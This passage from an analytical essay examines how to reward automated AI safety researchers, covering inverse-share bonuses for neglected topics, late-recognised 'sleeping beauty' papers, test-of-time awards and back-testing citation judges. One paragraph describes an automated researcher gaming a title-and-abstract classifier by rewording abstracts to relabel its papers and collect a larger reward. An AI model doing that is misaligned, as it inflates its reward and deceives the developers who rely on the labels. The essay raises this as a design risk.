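share of A / share of B = (reward for A / reward for B)^(1/α)

If A's unweighted reward is three times B's, A ends up with 75% of the effort at α = 1 and 90% at α = 0.5. A fixed judge can't respond to crowding in this way.

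The updates have to be fast because conferences publish their decisions only a few times a year, and an automated researcher could write 100 papers on AI welfare in between. With α = 1 and a fixed weight, those papers would earn as much as about 33,000 equally well-received interpretability papers. If the weight fell after each paper, they would earn as much as about 2,800.

### Where the weight cancels out

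In Kale and colleagues' system, the weight would have no effect. For each goal, training subtracts the four ideas' average reward from each idea's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If the four ideas earn 0, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5, multiplying those rewards by 24 doesn't change the result. To favour a neglected problem, the developer would have to put it on the list of goals more often.

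The weight could matter in Tong and colleagues' system, where the eight competing ideas may address different problems. Suppose that seven are about interpretability and one is about agent foundations, and that the agent foundations idea wins only one of its seven comparisons, for a reward of 0.14. At α = 1, the weight raises this to 3.5, while an interpretability idea that wins every comparison gets only 1. At α = 0.5, the reward becomes 0.70, just below that of an interpretability idea with five wins. If the agent foundations idea won no comparisons, its reward would be zero under any weight, so the weight cannot help a topic that the judge always ranks last.

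### Rare for a reason

A problem may have few papers because people tried it and got nowhere, or because it doesn't matter much. The formula treats these cases the same as real neglect. At α = 1, an AI-welfare paper needs only about 1/330 of an interpretability paper's recognition to earn the same reward. A judge is also likely to make its worst mistakes on topics it has rarely seen, and the weight magnifies those mistakes most.

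An automated researcher could also collect the bonus without changing its research. The classifier used for the record of accepted papers uses only titles and abstracts. It might label an interpretability paper as AI welfare if the researcher wrote in the abstract that the method might reveal whether models suffer. Changing a paper's label from scheming to model organisms would multiply its reward by almost seven. Classifying papers by their experiments would make this harder. Hiding the labels from the model would help less, because reinforcement learning can reinforce the abstracts that earn more reward even if the model never sees a label.

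The choice of categories largely determines how the reward is divided. If the compilers had counted AI welfare as part of policy and governance, the combined topic would have 28 papers, and the advantage of an AI-welfare paper at α = 1 would fall from about 330 to 23. If they had split interpretability into ten equal parts, every interpretability paper would receive ten times the reward. A problem that nobody has named yet has no category, so a classifier would probably put the first paper on it under a large neighbouring topic, where it would get a low weight. The weight can therefore help a named topic with few papers, such as control, but it gives researchers little encouragement to discover new problems.

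### Asking experts about whole topics

A developer could avoid treating all rare topics alike by asking experts what each one is worth. Effective altruists often compare causes by their importance, their tractability (how much progress a given amount of work buys) and their neglectedness. The same idea gives a better weight:

weight = importance × tractability × (1 / share)^α

Suppose experts think that agent foundations matters twice as much as interpretability, but that the same amount of work on it makes only a tenth as much progress. These two factors multiply to 0.2. A paper on agent foundations would then earn 4.9 times as much as an equally well-received interpretability paper at α = 1, and about the same at α = 0.5. The choice of α still matters a lot, but a topic that experts consider hopeless no longer gets a large bonus just because few people work on it.

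Scoring topics takes much less work than scoring ideas. If ten experts gave two numbers for each of the 17 topics, the developer would have 340 numbers, and the experts could revise them every year. The experts would often disagree, since different views of importance, tractability and novelty were a common cause of disagreement among the researchers in TASTE. But counts alone give weights that differ by a factor of 330, and even rough scores could correct some of that difference.

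With such estimates, a developer could reserve a fixed share of the training goals for each topic and compare ideas only with others on the same topic, and might then not need a weight. An automated researcher would gain little by relabelling its work, though it could still drift towards an easier question under the assigned name. Funders of human researchers can do something similar by inviting proposals on chosen topics. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment team, says it looks for neglected approaches because it thinks researchers have explored only a small part of the plausible ideas.

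### Papers that readers discovered late

The second correction assumes that people can judge a paper better after more time has passed. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers from the sciences and social sciences, spanning more than a century, for those that went almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracted many citations.

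They measured the delay by drawing a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they calculated how far the paper fell below the line, then added up the results:

B = sum of (citations on the line − actual citations) / (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of 0. If a paper gets no citations until its tenth year and then gets 20, the line rises by 2 a year and the gaps add up to a B of 90. That would put it among the top 1% of papers, which have a B of at least 33.

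Some papers took much longer to attract attention. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, the method Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, took off in 2002. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete took off in 1994, so famous authors do not guarantee early attention. Chance doesn't explain these cases. When Ke's group randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper had a B above 30, but with the real citations, one reached 1,722.

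Ke and colleagues found that delays in recognition form a continuum, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They take this as evidence against judging papers by their early citations. Still, most papers have a low B, and nearly 90% had already passed their citation peak and declined sharply. Waiting changes the judgment of a minority of papers, so the case for waiting depends on how valuable those papers are.

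Novel papers are more likely to attract citations late. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) sorted 87,475 papers from 1970 into ten groups by novelty. The most novel papers had a new burst of citations after the first decade, while the least novel did not. Wang and colleagues, who also studied novelty, recommend counting citations for longer than the usual two or three years.

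Late recognition often comes from outside the field. For about 80% of the 1,000 strongest cases in Ke's data, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Counting only citations from safety papers could therefore miss the influence of an agent foundations paper that economists or biologists took up 15 years later.

Other evidence suggests that waiting matters less. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes several studies that found measures of impact change little with the length of the citation window, so a short window is good enough. These findings are compatible with Ke's results, because an overall ranking can be stable while a few unusual papers move a long way. Waiting also makes sense only up to a point. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, the chance that a paper with almost no citations will ever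 attract many falls rapidly the longer it goes without them.

Tong and colleagues can train only on the citations received so far. They argue that a paper with more long-term impact typically keeps its lead after an initial period, but acknowledge that some papers become influential late. Kale and colleagues use a paper's average citations per year over its lifetime, which gives late citations too little weight. A paper that got all 20 of its citations in its tenth year averages 2 a year, which puts it in the second-lowest band, with a reward of 1.25. Counting only its latest year would put it in the second-highest band, with a reward of 3.75. Using recent citations instead would give papers that become influential late more credit without a longer wait.

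### Early luck does not wash out

Waiting helps less if early popularity attracts later citations. In the standard model of this process, the chance that the next citation goes to a paper is proportional to the citations it already has. Suppose two papers are equally good, but by luck one starts with 6 citations and the other with 4. The first paper's expected share stays at 60% however long one waits. By the time the two have 100 citations between them, the expected gap has grown from 2 citations to 20.

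A longer wait could therefore teach the judge to prefer the luckier of two papers. If they have 6 and 4 citations, the gap is too small for the pair to enter Tong and colleagues' training data, but at 60 and 40 the pair qualifies.

Real citations don't follow the rule exactly, since papers are cited less as they age and some long-ignored papers are eventually noticed. But *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) found a similar bias in citations to physics papers and legal opinions. Among legal opinions that people had been exposed to equally often, the most popular were about ten times as likely to attract a citation as the least popular. Some of that difference may reflect quality, which the study did not separate from influence.

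### Awards and payment after the fact

Conferences already reassess old papers for test-of-time awards, usually after ten years. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes how one committee chose its winner. The committee ranked all NeurIPS papers from 2010 by citations and kept those with at least about 500, which left 16. Four people read these over two weeks, and all ranked the same paper first. It introduced a faster way to find topics in large collections of text.

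The four readers used their own judgement to choose the winner, but they read only papers selected by citation count, so a paper with 100 citations had no chance, however important it was. Other winners were also well known. NeurIPS (2025) chose Faster R-CNN, a system for finding objects in images, which had more than 56,700 citations, and one of the two winners at NeurIPS (2024) had more than 85,000. The chairs at ICLR (2025) reviewed the papers from 2015 for lasting influence and picked Adam, a method that developers use to train a large share of today's neural networks.

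These awards measure lasting influence among papers already famous, and each conference gives only one or two a year, which is far too few to train a judge. The accepted record starts in 2019, so its first papers will not be ten years old until 2029. A committee could still use the same method without the shortlist, by reading a random sample of old papers and deciding which had turned out to be useful.

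Retroactive funding pays people for work after others have seen what it achieved. Optimism, which runs a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has paid for open-source software this way since 2021. Supporters of the approach argue that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Voters judge which work was useful, so they can reward a tool or dataset that attracts few citations, but they may overlook useful work they have never heard of.

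Unlike human researchers, an automated researcher doesn't need an income while it waits for such a payment, but its developer will probably have replaced the model before the verdict arrives. If so, the verdict can only help train the judge for a later model.

### What each year of waiting costs

The accepted record shows how expensive a delay would be. If a developer in 2026 used only papers above a minimum age, the following would remain:

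| Minimum age | Newest papers | Safety papers left | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2026 | 2,328 | 100% |
| 1 year | 2025 | 1,329 | 57% |
| 2 years | 2024 | 585 | 25% |
| 3 years | 2023 | 215 | 9% |
| 5 years | 2021 | 66 | 3% |
| 9 years | 2017 | 0 | 0% |

The number of safety papers has roughly doubled each year, so each extra year of waiting removes about half of the remaining data. A five-year wait would leave the judge with 66 safety papers, all written before ChatGPT came out, with almost nothing on scheming or tests for dangerous capabilities. In Wang and colleagues' study, moderately novel articles needed nine years to show an advantage, and a wait that long would leave no safety papers.

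A judge could still learn from the many older papers in the rest of computer science. It might learn which early signs, such as use by several separate groups, go with lasting value, and apply this to recent safety papers. Tong and colleagues similarly propose modelling how citations develop over time. It is unknown whether signs from older fields would carry over to research on scheming or control.

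Some topics need only a short wait. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they re-tested in the same year that ICLR accepted those defences. A developer could learn a lot by checking after a year whether a defence still worked. Citation counts would be less informative, since a paper that breaks a defence also cites it. For benchmarkable problems, the choice of measure may matter more than the length of the wait.

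### Testing a judge on the past

A developer could test either correction on old papers before relying on it. For example, they could train a judge on papers and citations up to 2016, have it score papers from 2017, and ask experts today which of those papers proved valuable. Repeating this with different delays and values of α would show which combination gives the most reward to the valuable papers. Alignment has too few old papers for this, so the test would have to use another field, such as computer security.

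A language model released in 2026 has been trained on text about what happened after 2017. It may recognise a famous abstract and use the paper's later success to judge it. Rewriting the abstract hides the paper's identity, but the training data still includes information about which topics became popular. A back-test could therefore greatly overstate how well the judge would choose problems in real use.

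Tong and colleagues checked whether their models were relying on memory of particular papers by testing them on papers that appeared after the starting models. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, two of the model families they trained, came out in 2024, before any of the 904 test pairs from 2025. Training raised these models' accuracy by 13.3 to 42.9 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3 judge, whose starting model came out in August 2025, scored 80.9% on pairs from January to July and 80.4% on pairs from September to December. The larger one scored 83.4% and 81.4%. Memory therefore seems to explain little of the models' accuracy.

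But the group collected the citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. The test shows that a judge can predict early citations to papers it has never seen. It doesn't show whether the judge can predict late recognition. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so a five-year test on papers it can't have read won't be possible until late 2029.

One way around this is to train a new language model only on text written before 2017. That model would be free of hindsight, but it would be trained on much less text than the models developers use, so a poor result would be hard to interpret. Another check, which requires no new training, is to give the same old papers to two existing models with different release dates. If the newer model was much better at spotting the papers that succeeded late, but no better on papers published after both models were released,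 its advantage on the old papers would probably be hindsight.

### Using both corrections

Giving neglected topics more weight could offset the early popularity that waiting doesn't correct for, and waiting could show which rare topics deserved the extra reward. But the two corrections interfere with each other. Neglected topics are often new, so a long wait removes the papers that could teach a judge what good work on them looks like, and the weight then multiplies the judge's unreliable scores. If the developer also calculated each topic's share of papers from old papers, a topic with no papers before 2022 would have a share of zero and therefore an infinite weight. The shares should come from current papers even if the judge learns from old ones.

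A successful bonus for neglected topics also distorts later citation counts. If it raised agent foundations from 8 papers a year to 80, and each new paper cited five from the year before, the earlier papers would average 50 citations. The next judge would learn that the topic was popular, although the developer's bonus had made it popular. Waiting until the topic stopped growing would make the bonus's effect easier to notice, but those citations would stay in the totals.

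A developer could reduce these problems by giving only part of the bonus at first. With α = 0.3, a paper on agent foundations would immediately receive 2.6 times the reward of an equally well-received interpretability paper. A few years later, people would read the work, and a new judge would learn to give higher rewards to the kinds of work they had found useful. This is feasible while the rare topics stay small. The eleven smallest topics have 267 accepted papers in total, and four people reading at the pace of the NeurIPS award committee could finish them in about eight months. If automated researchers added hundreds of papers a month, the four readers could still read a random sample and estimate how much of the work on each topic had been worth rewarding.
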